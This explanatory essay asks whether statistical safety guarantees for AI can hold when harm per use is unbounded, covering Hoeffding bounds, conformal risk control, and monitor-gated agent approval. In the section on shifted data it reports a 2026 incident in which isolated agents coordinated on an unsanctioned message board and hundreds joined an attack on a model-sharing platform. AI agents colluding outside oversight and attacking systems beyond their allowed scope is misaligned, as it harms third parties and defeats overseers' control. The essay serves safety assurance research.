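# Whether Bounded-Harm Assumptions Behind Statistical Safety Guarantees Can Hold for AI

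## What does a statistical safety guarantee promise?

A statistical safety guarantee limits how badly a system will behave in future use. It is based on a sample of tested cases and has a stated chance of being wrong. Many guarantees for artificial intelligence (AI) limit the average harm that a system does, and their proofs assume that the harm from a single use can never exceed some known number. That assumption is trivially true for a chatbot's rudeness on a scale from 0 to 1, but it is far from obvious for an AI agent that can move money or run a laboratory.

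Regulation creates part of the demand for such guarantees. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that the European Union's AI Act and its counterparts elsewhere require acceptable risk without defining "acceptable" numerically. They want a public authority to set a maximum failure probability, as aviation does (one in a billion per working hour for a critical function such as flight control), and a statistical test to decide whether the system meets it. A mathematical proof covering every possible input would be better, but computing one becomes intractable for networks of more than a few thousand neurons, so testers use sampling instead. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), quantitative limits on risk could one day give assurances like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but the methods of 2025 could not give strong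 assurance about frontier AI.

### From harm to a number

To apply statistics to harm, someone has to score it as a number. The score for one use or one event is called the *loss*. It is never negative, and it may count deaths or dollars, or be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of software that reads brain scans, where the loss is 100 for failing to list a stroke among the possible diagnoses and 0.1 for failing to list "normal". A hospital would have to choose these figures, because they don't follow from a theorem.

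*Risk* describes the whole population of uses. Unless a writer names another measure, it means the expected loss, which is the average loss per use if the system ran forever under unchanged conditions. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for choosing a language model's standing instructions, strictly distinguishes loss from risk because a good average can hide very bad answers to some users.

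A tester can only estimate the risk from a finite sample, which may make the risk look lower than it is, so the user of a guarantee picks two numbers in advance. The *tolerance*, α, is the highest risk that the user accepts. The *error probability*, δ, is the highest acceptable chance that the guarantee fails because of a misleading sample. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk is at most α. Bates and colleagues suggest thinking of δ as about 10%, while a sensible α depends on the units of the loss.

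The probability in the guarantee applies to the limit that the tester calculates, not to the risk itself. The system's true risk is a fixed, unknown number, while the calculated limit changes from sample to sample, as Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019) explain in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*. If a regulator tests 100 systems at δ = 0.05 and all of them are slightly over the tolerance, it should expect to pass at most about five.

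All this holds only if the tested cases come from the same conditions as later use and are independent, meaning that one outcome carries no information about another. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for deciding which actions of an AI agent may go ahead unchecked, keeps only one record from each multi-step task because the steps of a hard task tend to fail together. Levy and Perl restrict their certificate to random variation in the inputs, so it does not cover an attacker who searches for an input that causes failure. A related method, conformal risk control, requires only exchangeable data (data whose order carries no information). *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses it to limit how often, on average, a phone agent carries out a harmful action unsupervised.

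### Three kinds of promise

Some guarantees limit the average loss. *IntroConformal* (2026), for instance, describes a filter for false statements by AI models that answer questions about images. Its guarantee limits the average share of false claims in a response.

Other guarantees limit the chance of a bad event. Levy and Perl's worked example is a car's emergency braking system, where the bad event is a failure to recognise a pedestrian. Every such failure counts the same, whatever the car's speed.

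A guarantee may also concern a quantile, the loss that a stated share of cases stays below. Zollo and colleagues imagine a company that wants 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of its chatbot's outputs score below 0.05 for toxicity. This guarantee would not limit how toxic the remaining outputs, up to 7.5% of the total, could be.

Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022) built a single framework in *Quantile Risk Control* that covers averages, quantiles and conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over a stated worst share of cases. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) criticises an earlier method for often overestimating the risk, which makes its limits too cautious.

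The choice among these promises matters most when losses are rare and large. Take a system that does no harm in 999 uses out of 1,000 and fails in the remaining one, and compare two prices for the failure:

| Measure | A failure costs $1,000 | A failure costs $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per use | $1 | $1,000 |
| Chance of a failure | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Loss that 99% of uses stay within | $0 | $0 |
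| CVaR, worst 1% of uses | $100 | $100,000 |

When the failure became a thousand times worse, two of the four rows did not change. A promise about the average or CVaR depends on how severe the failures are, so anyone worried about catastrophe has good reason to want one. That dependence also makes the promise hard to prove, because a tester who has never seen the million-dollar failure still has to allow for it.

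### Hoeffding's inequality

The standard tool for proving a limit on an average is a concentration inequality, a theorem that limits how far a sample average is likely to lie from the true one. The best known is Hoeffding's, from 1963. Take n independent losses, each between 0 and a known bound B. Write μ for their true average and M for the average in the sample. Then for any t > 0,

P(μ − M ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt² / B²).

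The chance that the sample makes the system look better than it is by t or more falls exponentially as the sample grows. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general version, which applies to sums, allows each variable its own range, and has the sum of the squared ranges in the denominator. If all n ranges have width B, their squares add up to nB², and dividing the sum of the variables by n to get an average gives the bound above.

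To turn this into a guarantee, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ,

μ ≤ M + B · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The second term adds a safety margin to what the tester saw. The system passes if the result is no higher than α.

Suppose B = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0; dividing by 20,000 gives 0.00015, and the square root of that is the margin, about 0.012. A tester who measured an average loss of 0.010 can therefore guarantee a risk of at most 0.022. Doubling B doubles the margin to about 0.024, and getting back to 0.012 takes four times as many cases. With B = 1,000 the margin is about 12, and getting back to 0.012 takes a million times as many cases, or ten billion. By comparison, tightening δ from 0.05 to 0.001 widens the margin by only about half.

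The upper limit depends on the full value of B, even if no tested case came anywhere near B. If B is 1,000, ten thousand uses without any harm still give an upper limit of 12.

If the harm in each case is at most B, one case can shift the average of n cases by at most B/n, so no single result matters much in a large sample. The cases are also independent, so high and low results partly cancel, and the typical error of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The bound also limits how much harm undetected failures can add to the true average. A kind of failure that never appeared in 10,000 cases probably has a frequency below about 3 in 10,000. At that frequency, it would add less than about 0.0003 × B to the true average, whereas without a bound it could add any amount.

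Even with a bound of 1, the margin can be a problem. Zhang and colleagues score the consequence of a wrong action between 0 and 1 and tested their rule in a simulation, where the true risk is known. With 40,000 records per simulated run and an allowance for trying 20 settings at once, the margin was about 0.010. At a tolerance of 0.014, the rule approved a policy whose true risk was 0.0035. At stricter tolerances it approved nothing. Levy and Perl count it as an advantage that a developer can calculate the necessary sample size beforehand, and they mention aviation's figure of one in a billion at 99% confidence. For those figures, the formula gives a sample size of about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ independent cases, all free of failure. Methods designed for losses that are always either 0 or 1 need far fewer cases, but still billions.

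Learned-Miller and Thomas class Hoeffding's inequality among the "valid but weak" methods, and stronger ones exist. Bates and colleagues compared several and recommend one by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which gives tighter results when losses vary little. In their simulations with a bound of 1, roughly 1,000 cases were enough for a tolerance of 0.1 and about 10,000 for 0.001. These methods get stronger guarantees from the same data, but they still need B. The comparison covers only losses with a known upper limit, and the new interval that Learned-Miller and Thomas propose also requires a known finite range.

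### Light and heavy tails

How much damage an unknown or very large B does depends on how often large losses occur. Here are two lists of losses:

- 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7
- 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7,000

The median, or middle value, is 4 in both lists. The mean is 4 in the first list and 1,003 in the second. A tester who saw only the first six entries would compute a mean of 3.5 for either list and could not tell the lists apart.

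A seven-item list has no tail in the technical sense, but it shows what a tail does. In a light-tailed distribution the chance of a very large loss falls at least exponentially. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the chance of a loss above 10 is about 1 in 22,000, and above 20 it is about 1 in 500 million. In a heavy-tailed distribution the chance falls more slowly than that. The usual example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding x is (θ/x)ᵏ, where θ is the smallest possible loss and k, the tail index, sets how heavy the tail is. With θ = 1 and k = 1, a loss above 10 has a chance of 1 in 10, and a loss above 20 still has 1 in 20. (Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, provides ways to estimate k.)

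The average loss can be infinite even when every single loss is finite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) illustrates this with the St. Petersburg lottery. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails and receives 2 dollars if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. The chance of each prize halves as the prize doubles, so every possible length of game adds 1 dollar to the expected payout. Because there are infinitely many possible lengths, the expected payout is infinite. Simple mechanisms can also produce an infinite mean. If 1 is divided by a random number drawn evenly between 0 and 1, half of the results lie below 2, but the mean is infinite.

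For a Pareto distribution with tail index k, the mean is infinite when k is 1 or less, and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is infinite when k is 2 or less. When k is between 1 and 2, the sample average still approaches the true mean, but the 1/√n rule no longer applies. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) treats the "80/20" pattern, with a tail index of about 1.13, as a typical case. About 92% of observations from this distribution fall below the true mean, so most samples look reassuring until a very large loss occurs. Halving the error of an average takes roughly 400 times as much data at this tail index, compared with four times as much when the variance is finite.

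When the mean is infinite, the sample average has no finite value to approach. It can jump when a huge loss comes in, sink slowly and jump again, and it tends to climb as the sample grows. Pooling cases does not help either. *Risk aggregation and stochastic dominance for a class of heavy-tailed distributions* (2024) proves that, for a class of infinite-mean distributions that includes the Pareto, the average of several independent losses is at least as likely to exceed any given level as a single loss.

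Chen and Wang defend the use of infinite-mean models even though the world is finite. They grant that the total amount of money in finance is limited, but argue that these models often fit the records of catastrophic losses better than the alternatives do, and that cutting the tail off at a chosen point can give varying or even misleading results. That seems right to me as far as the arithmetic goes, because a ceiling makes the mean finite, but if the tail below it is heavy, the mean depends on where the ceiling is set.

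A known bound removes these difficulties, since losses that never exceed B have a mean of at most B and a finite variance. Some losses are bounded by definition, such as a failure indicator or a consequence score on a scale from 0 to 1. Counts of deaths and dollar losses have no upper limit by definition. Hoeffding's inequality takes B as given, so applying it to harm done by an AI system requires a separate justification for B.

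## Where does the bound on harm enter the methods now in use?

In Hoeffding's inequality, the bound B multiplies the safety margin around a sample average. Conformal risk control instead substitutes B for the loss that the next use will cause. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for systems with an adjustable setting, λ, where a higher λ means more caution.

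Suppose an AI agent handles a company's email. A monitor assigns a suspicion score between 0 and 1 to each action the agent proposes, and a person has to approve every action that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the system more cautious. The loss is 1 if a harmful action goes through without approval and 0 otherwise.

### Standing in for the unseen loss

The tester proceeds in three steps:

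1. Collect n calibration cases, which are past cases with a known outcome.
2. For each setting, work out the loss that every case would have caused, and take the average, R(λ).
3. Choose the least cautious setting for which n/(n+1) × R(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α.

Multiplying the last line by n + 1 gives a form that is easier to use: the total calibration loss plus B must not exceed (n + 1)α. With 99 cases and a tolerance of 0.05, the budget is 5. Here are some invented results for the email agent, with three different values of B:

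| Approval needed above a score of | Total loss in 99 cases | Total + B, if B = 1 | If B = 4 | If B = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11 | 12 | 15 | 17 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

With the same 99 records, the tester can use a threshold of 0.5 if B, the most harm the next case could cause, is 1. If B is 4, only a threshold of 0.3 stays within the harm limit, and if B is 6, no threshold does.

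When no setting passes, the tester falls back on the most cautious one. The theorem assumes that this setting is safe, with a loss of at most α in every case. For the email agent, the setting might require human approval for every action, which would satisfy the assumption if the approvers made no mistakes. The guarantee then depends entirely on that assumption and not on the calibration data.

Even if no calibration case did any harm, B/(n + 1) has to be at most α, so the tester needs n ≥ B/α − 1. With B = 1, that means at least 19 harmless cases for a tolerance of α = 0.05, and at least 999 for α = 0.001.

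The proof starts with an imaginary tester who knows all n + 1 losses, including the next one, and chooses the least cautious setting at which they average at most α. Because the data are exchangeable, the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that setting is the average, which is at most α. A real tester doesn't know the next loss and uses the bound B in its place. Since B is at least as large as the true loss, the real tester's setting is at least as cautious as the imaginary tester's. Extra caution never raises the loss, so the real tester's expected loss is also at most α.

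The last step fails if B is too low. Suppose that one use in 1,000 causes a loss of 1,000 at every setting except the most cautious, that all other uses are harmless, and that the tester enters B = 1. About 91% of samples of 99 independent cases contain no failure, so the tester would see no sign of the mistake and would choose the least cautious setting. Averaged over all samples, the expected loss of the next use is about 0.91, which is 18 times the tolerance of 0.05.

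Unlike Hoeffding's inequality, this guarantee has no error probability δ. It bounds an expectation over both the next case and the random draw of the calibration sample, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains for losses between 0 and 1. An unlucky sample can therefore lead to a setting whose true risk is above α, as long as the average risk over all possible samples is not. In return, the margin added for B is smaller. With 10,000 cases, conformal risk control adds 0.0001 × B to the (slightly scaled-down) sample average, while Hoeffding's inequality at δ = 0.05 adds 0.012 × B.

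Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on four tasks, with 1,000 random splits of the data for each:

| Loss | Calibration cases | Tolerance | Average loss on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a polyp's pixels that the software missed | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.0987 |
| Share of the objects in a photograph that it missed | 4,000 | 0.1 | 0.0996 |
| Distance from the right category in a tree of categories, divided by the tree's depth | 30,000 | 0.05 | 0.0499 |
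| Mismatch between an answer's words and those of a correct answer | 2,500 | 0.3 | 0.2996 |

The average losses are very close to the tolerances. Under mild extra conditions, the expected loss cannot fall more than 2B/(n + 1) below α, so with B = 1 and thousands of cases, the method is only slightly more cautious than it needs to be. All four losses lie between 0 and 1 because of how they are calculated, so setting B = 1 did not require measuring how much harm a missed polyp could do.

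### The empirical Bernstein bound

Anyone who wants a limit on the risk with a stated confidence, such as 95%, still needs a concentration inequality. The empirical Bernstein bound, in the form that Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil proved in 2009, differs from Hoeffding's inequality by taking into account how much the observed losses varied. For n independent losses between 0 and B, with sample average M and sample variance V, the true average μ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

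μ ≤ M + √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7B ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The middle term is small when the losses vary little and zero when they are all equal. The last term doesn't depend on the observed losses. After 10,000 harmless uses, M and V are both zero, and at δ = 0.05 the limit is about 0.00086 × B. This is 14 times smaller than Hoeffding's margin, but it is still proportional to B.

Some term of this kind is unavoidable, because a failure too rare to appear in the sample leaves both M and V at zero, however much harm it would cause.

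### Losses that can rise with caution

Conformal risk control also requires that more caution never increases the loss, and many useful losses don't meet this requirement. Suppose a chatbot's answer contains four claims, one of them false, and a filter deletes the claims the chatbot is least confident about. If the false claim is one of the confident ones, a strict filter might delete two true claims and raise the false share from a quarter to a half. In 2022, Angelopoulos and colleagues gave an example of such a loss whose expected value under their method comes arbitrarily close to the upper bound B, whatever the tolerance.

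Several 2026 papers address this problem. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) replaces the requirement that the loss be monotonic with a requirement that the procedure be stable. He compares the tester's procedure, which uses n cases, with a reference procedure that also uses the next case. If the tester's expected loss is at most s higher than the reference procedure's, and the reference procedure keeps its expected loss to at most α − s, then the tester's expected loss is at most α.

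As Angelopoulos points out, the proof of this theorem needs no bound on the loss, but the bound returns in the calculation of s. For losses that change smoothly with the setting, his calculation starts from the fact that removing one of n + 1 cases shifts the average by at most 1/(n + 1), because the losses lie between 0 and 1. Removing a case with a loss of a million could shift the average, and therefore the chosen setting, much further. His applications are image classifiers that may decline to answer, outlines of tumours in medical images, and predictions of reoffending.

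Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) ask in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* how far the original rule can overshoot when the tester chooses among m settings. The more settings there are, the likelier it is that an unsafe one looks safe by luck. They prove that for independent cases the expected loss exceeds α by at most

B √( ln(2m) / (2n) ) + B / ( 2 √( 2n ln(2m) ) ).

With B = 1, 100 settings and 10,000 cases, this comes to 0.018. Doubling the number of settings raises it only to 0.019. A better proof would not remove the problem, because the paper also constructs cases in which the overshoot shrinks no faster than √(ln m / n). Its assumption is easier to meet than the original one in one respect, because the most cautious setting has to be safe on average but not in every case. The paper tests the result on synthetic classification data and on object detection in images.

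### Moving away from a safe policy

In this literature, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. A developer often has an old policy with an acceptable record and a new one that should perform better but has no record. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) show how to use data from the old policy to limit how far the new one may depart from it.

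For each action, the developer divides its probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one and caps this ratio at a number c. The combined policy then gives each action a probability proportional to the smaller of the new policy's probability and c times the old policy's. A very small c gives almost exactly the old policy, and a very large one gives the new policy.

To check a value of c, the developer reweights the old cases. An action that the mixture would take twice as often counts double. The next, unseen case gets the loss B and the largest weight that any action could have. If the weighted average loss is at most α, the value passes. The developer starts with a small c, increases it step by step and keeps the last value before the first failure. In use, software proposes actions from one of the two policies and rejects some at random so that the remaining actions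 follow the mixture.

The effect of B grows as the new policy moves away from the old one. Suppose there are 99 old cases with a weight of 1 each. If the next case also has a weight of 1, B gets 1% of the total weight in the average. If the next case could have a weight of 10, B gets 10/109, or about 9%. With B = 1 and α = 0.05, that value of c then fails even if none of the 99 cases did any harm.

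B also appears in the guarantee, which is that the expected loss is at most α + max(α, B − α) × ε. Here ε measures how much the chosen cap would change, relative to its size, if another case replaced one of the calibration cases. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 0.069 when B = 1 and about 20 when B = 1,000.

The theorem also requires exact weights, which are impractical to compute. Prinster and colleagues therefore approximate them and estimate the largest weight from a sample of actions. This seems to be a weak point for safety, because a rare action with a much larger weight could easily be missing from the sample.

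They report three experiments:

| Task | Loss | Tolerance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting doubtful claims from medical answers | Share of the remaining claims that are false | 0.5% to 10%, in 20 steps | At or below the tolerance at every step, with at least as many true claims kept as under rival methods |
| Choosing training data for three prediction tasks | 1 if the chosen record breaks an artificial rule, otherwise 0 | 20% | Within the tolerance, while prediction errors fell |
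| Designing sequences of symbols, as a stand-in for designing proteins | 1 if the sequence is unusable, otherwise 0 | Several levels | Over 80% unusable without the method; with tolerances above 60%, slightly better designs than without it |

The medical experiment tests a related extension of conformal risk control from the same paper, because deleting claims can raise the share of the remaining claims that are false. Its results are averaged over 25 random splits of a collection of medical questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old model, wrote the answers and judged whether each claim agreed with a reference answer, so the measured loss is only as accurate as those judgements. The experiment on training data began with 48 records and added ten more, one at a time. For the sequences, the researchers used a tiny language model with 14 million parameters.

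The results support the idea that limiting risk can improve performance, since the system wastes fewer attempts on unusable actions. They are weaker evidence about dangerous systems, because a tolerance of 60% makes sense for failed laboratory designs and little else, and none of the losses measures how severe a failure is.

Prinster and colleagues also prove that a bound is not sufficient by itself. Their counterexample concerns the extension that they used for the medical answers, in which the tester starts at the safest setting and relaxes it until the budget runs out. It has three cases, two of which serve for calibration while the remaining one comes next. With a tolerance of 0.2 and B = 0.3, the losses are:

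| | Setting 1 (least cautious) | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Safest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Case B | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Case C | 0.15 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

The losses on the two calibration cases can total at most 3 × 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.3. If A comes next, the losses on B and C total exactly 0.3 at each of the first three settings, so the tester relaxes to setting 1, where the loss on A is 0.3. If B comes next, the losses on A and C total 0.45 at setting 1, so the tester stops at setting 2, where the loss on B is 0.3. If C comes next, the tester has to stop at setting 3, where the loss on C is 0.3. The expected loss is therefore 0.3, one and a half times the tolerance, although every loss is within the bound.

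The remedy is to require smoothness, meaning that a small change in the setting causes only a small change in the loss. Developers usually cannot check this, because it depends on the outside world. Conformal Policy Control instead requires smoothness of the developer's own policy, which capping the ratio ensures. The drawback is the term with ε, which the developer can reduce only by making the choice of c less sensitive to single cases.

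### The improvement of October 2026

Conformal risk control usually leaves part of the tolerated risk unused. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (Bai and Ramdas, 2026) describes a way to use it. The tester adds one conceivable next case to the n calibration cases, treats each of the n + 1 cases in turn as the unseen one, and adds up the losses. If the total is below the permitted (n + 1)α, the tester divides the difference equally among the n + 1 cases. The tester repeats this for every other conceivable next case, then relaxes the setting as far as these shares allow. The resulting rule is never more cautious than the original.

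One test used images from 100 categories and let the system answer with a set of possible labels. The loss measured labelling errors, the tolerance was 15%, and each run had 50 calibration images. The original rule produced an average loss of 14.21%. After several rounds of the improvement, the loss was 14.95% and the average number of labels per answer had fallen from 10.8 to 8.9. The method still requires exchangeable data and a loss that never exceeds B and never rises as the system becomes more cautious. The tester must also know what the loss would be for every possible next case, which is easy for a list of 100 labels and very hard for an agent with access to the internet.

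Bai and Ramdas start from a variant of the original rule, proposed by Yeh and colleagues in 2025, that may matter more for harm. It replaces B with a known ceiling that falls as the setting becomes more cautious. For an agent that makes payments, the setting could be the largest payment it can make without approval. With 999 calibration cases and a tolerance of $1 per use, the calibration losses plus B can total at most $1,000. If the least cautious setting allows payments of $10,000, then B is $10,000 and the original rule cannot approve any setting. Under the variant, the ceiling for a $100 payment limit is $100, so the tester can approve that limit if its calibration losses total at most $900. Someone still has to make sure that a $100 payment cannot cause more than $100 of harm.

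Their paper also shows why B is so hard to remove. A rule that ignores the order of the cases is valid for all exchangeable data only if the total just described is at most (n + 1)α for every possible collection of n + 1 cases. No single loss can be larger than the total, so a valid rule can never select a setting at which some conceivable case could produce a loss above (n + 1)α. Any such rule therefore needs a sample of at least B/α − 1 cases, where B is the largest loss possible at the chosen setting. Assuming that the cases are independent can reduce this minimum by a factor of about 2.7 at most, because a failure with a frequency of 1/(n + 1) is still missing from more than a third of samples.

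### When the next case is unlike the past ones

The losses in these experiments are shares, scores or yes-or-no outcomes, so a bound of 1 holds by construction. Exchangeability isn't guaranteed in this way, so for these losses it is the one of the two assumptions that can fail. A tester who measures harm in dollars or deaths has to justify both. A failure of exchangeability also does more damage when the bound on harm, B, is large. If one use in 1,000 after release is of a kind that never occurred in testing, such uses can raise the risk by as much as 0.001 × B.

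The most common failure is a change in use, as when people find new purposes for a system or developers connect it to new tools. For independent cases whose distribution changes, Angelopoulos and colleagues limit how much this can weaken the guarantee. Their limit uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. The tester sums this distance between each calibration case and the next case, multiplies the sum by B and adds the result to α. With 100 calibration cases, each at a distance of 0.001, this adds 0.1 × B. If B = 1, a guaranteed limit of 5% rises to 15%.

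If the tester knows how the mix of cases has changed, reweighting can restore the original guarantee. A kind of request that has become three times as common counts three times as much, and so does B when the next request is of that kind. Reweighting works only if the same request still leads to the same distribution of outcomes, and it cannot help with requests that had no chance of appearing in the calibration data, because there are no examples to reweight. Conformal Policy Control uses the same idea, with the advantage that developers can calculate how their own policy changed. It assumes that the situations the agent meets stay the same, and Prinster and colleagues say that a change in them may require new calibration.

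Their survey of earlier work also describes methods that adjust the setting after each observed loss. These methods can cope with arbitrary changes, even hostile ones, but they limit only the average loss over a very long run. That guarantee is reasonable for a stream of small errors but not for a single disaster, because the adjustment comes only after the harm has occurred.

Adversaries are harder to deal with because they look for the cases in which the system fails. If one prompt in 10,000 leads to a harmful answer, an attacker who finds such a prompt can send it repeatedly, and the failure rate for that user is then close to 100%. Angelopoulos and colleagues partly address this by having the tester replace every calibration loss with the worst loss that an attacker could cause by altering that case within stated limits, for instance by changing each pixel of an image slightly. The rest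 of the method is unchanged. This protects against alterations within those limits, provided that the tester can compute the worst one, but not against an attacker who submits an entirely different case.

Copies of one model can break the assumption even when users and attackers behave as before. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to an August 2026 report by the evaluator METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*.

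Counting this run as 1,200 independent cases would badly overstate the evidence. Hoeffding's inequality and the empirical Bernstein bound both require independence, so neither would apply. Even if the correlation between any two agents' outcomes is only 0.1, the average of 1,200 outcomes is about as precise as the average of ten independent ones.

Conformal risk control is more tolerant of connected cases, because they can still be exchangeable. If the next agent belongs to the same run and nothing distinguishes it from the others, they can fairly stand in for it. The same can't be assumed for an agent in a new run, which reads different messages. Even when the guarantee holds, it limits only the average loss, so harm can still be concentrated in a few runs. If all 1,200 agents join an attack in 5% of runs and none do in the rest, the average loss per agent is 0.05, which still meets a promised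 limit of 0.05.

None of the extensions to shifted data fixes this. Reweighting needs the probabilities of the new behaviour, and nobody can supply those for what agents will write to one another. The tester can instead treat a whole run of 1,200 agents as one observation, much as Zhang and colleagues keep a single record from each multi-step task. To keep the chance of an attack in the next run to 5%, the tester would need at least 19 comparable runs without an attack. If the loss is the number of agents that join the attack, the bound B rises to 1,200, and a tolerance of one agent per run requires at least 1,199 runs.

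## What can be proved when the largest possible harm is unknown or enormous?

Hoeffding's inequality, the empirical Bernstein bound and conformal risk control all need a value for B, the largest possible loss. Without one, no number of harmless tests can put an upper limit on average harm. If B is as large as the world's population, tests can establish a limit, but establishing a useful one would take thousands of years of worldwide use.

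### The Bahadur–Savage theorem

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that data alone cannot put an upper limit on an average. Suppose a regulator wants a test with at most a 5% chance of approving an AI system whose average harm is above the tolerance. The regulator assumes that the tested uses are independent and that the average harm is finite, but puts no ceiling on a single loss. Any such test then has at most a 5% chance of approving any system, even one that never does harm. The regulator would do just as well by ignoring the data and approving one system in 20 at random. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, state the theorem in this one-sided form.

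*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives the modern version, which concerns confidence intervals for the mean of a quantity that can be arbitrarily large in both directions. If a procedure turns a sample into a set of numbers that contains the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ for every distribution with a finite mean, then for each of those distributions the set also contains any other fixed number with probability at least 1 − δ. The set's expected length is therefore infinite. For example, a 95% interval with this guarantee for people's average height in metres would have to contain minus one million at least 95% of the time, and 10¹⁰⁰ at least as often.

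Sorting the cases by type doesn't help. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) proves the same result for averages that depend on known features of a case, such as the subject of a request.

### The proof

Suppose a system looks harmless and has an average loss of μ. A second hypothetical system behaves exactly like the first with probability 1 − q on each use and causes a loss of M with probability q. Its average loss is (1 − q)μ + qM, which is about μ + qM for small q. A sample of n independent uses misses the rare failure with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, and then looks just like a sample from the first system.

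Suppose a system has a probability q of 10⁻⁸ per use, or one in 100 million, of a failure that causes M = 8 billion deaths, roughly the world's population. A million trials have a 99% chance of missing the failure, but the average harm is 80 deaths per use, which is 80 million times a tolerance of one death per million uses.

The same construction works for every sample size n. A test's chances of approving the two systems differ by at most nq, because the samples differ only if a rare failure occurs. If the test approves the dangerous system at most 5% of the time, it approves the harmless one at most 5% + nq of the time. For any n, one can choose q small enough to make nq negligible, then choose M large enough that qM exceeds the tolerance. The harmless system's chance of approval is therefore at most 5%. A known bound on harm blocks this argument, because M can no longer grow to make up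 for a smaller q.

*Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016) describes the same fact geometrically. For any distribution and any chosen mean, there are distributions with that mean arbitrarily close to it in total variation distance. Wassily Hoeffding proved a more general result in *The Role of Assumptions in Statistical Decisions* (1956), published the same year as Bahadur and Savage's paper. He showed that no test can separate two sets of distributions if, at every sample size, some distribution in one set produces samples almost indistinguishable from those of some distribution in the other. He warned that relaxing assumptions far enough can leave a statistician with no rule better than one that ignores the observations.

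Several apparent ways out fail:

- **Collecting more data when the results look doubtful.** The original theorem already covers sampling plans that decide after each case whether to continue, as Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, explains.
- **Estimating B from the sample.** Chen lists the largest possible value of a distribution among the quantities that data cannot limit from above, along with the variance. The largest loss in the sample shows only that B is at least that large.
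- **Assuming that the variance is finite.** Adding a single possible loss of M leaves a finite variance finite, so the proof goes through as before. An assumption that puts a number on the variance is stronger and can support a guarantee.

The theorem applies to averages because one extreme value can move an average by any amount. It doesn't apply to medians or other quantiles. Medarametla and Candès (2021), in *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference*, point to a long-established interval for the median that needs no assumption about the tail and narrows as the sample grows.

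### Showing danger is possible, showing safety is not

Because harm cannot be negative, data can show that average harm is at least some amount, which the theorem would otherwise rule out. Unseen losses can only raise the average, so they cannot cancel the losses in the sample. But they can raise it without limit, so data cannot show that the average is below any given amount. A valid 95% upper limit has to be infinite at least 95% of the time.

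Zhu and Duchi study tests for data known only to be non-negative. One of them can be read as a bet. Suppose the tolerated average loss is $1 per use. A gambler starts with $1 and stakes a share t of their money at each use. If the use causes a loss of x dollars, the stake is multiplied by x, so the gambler's money is multiplied by 1 − t + tx. If the average loss is at most $1, the gambler cannot expect to gain, and the chance of finishing with $20 or more is at most 1 in 20. Finishing with $20 or more is therefore good evidence that the average loss is above $1.

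That argument holds for a value of t fixed in advance. Zhu and Duchi prove that the tester can instead choose the most profitable t after seeing all the losses. One divided by the final sum is still a valid p-value, so if the average is within the tolerance, it falls to 5% or lower at most 5% of the time. Statisticians had conjectured this since 2003.

Suppose 99 uses out of 100 cause no loss and the other one costs $1 million. The best share is about 1%, the gambler finishes with about $3,700, and the p-value is about 0.0003. Repeating the calculation for other tolerances shows, with 95% confidence, that the average loss is at least $188 per use. A test that Norbert Gaffke proposed in 2005 gives a higher lower bound of about $513. *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) shows that for independent losses, the p-value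 from Gaffke's test is never larger than the gambler's.

If all 100 uses are harmless, the gambler does best by staking nothing and finishes with the original dollar. The p-value is 1, and it would still be 1 after a million more harmless uses. In their introduction, Zhu and Duchi mention a possible application, certifying that average spending stays within a budget, but without an upper limit on spending, their tests can only show that the average exceeds the budget.

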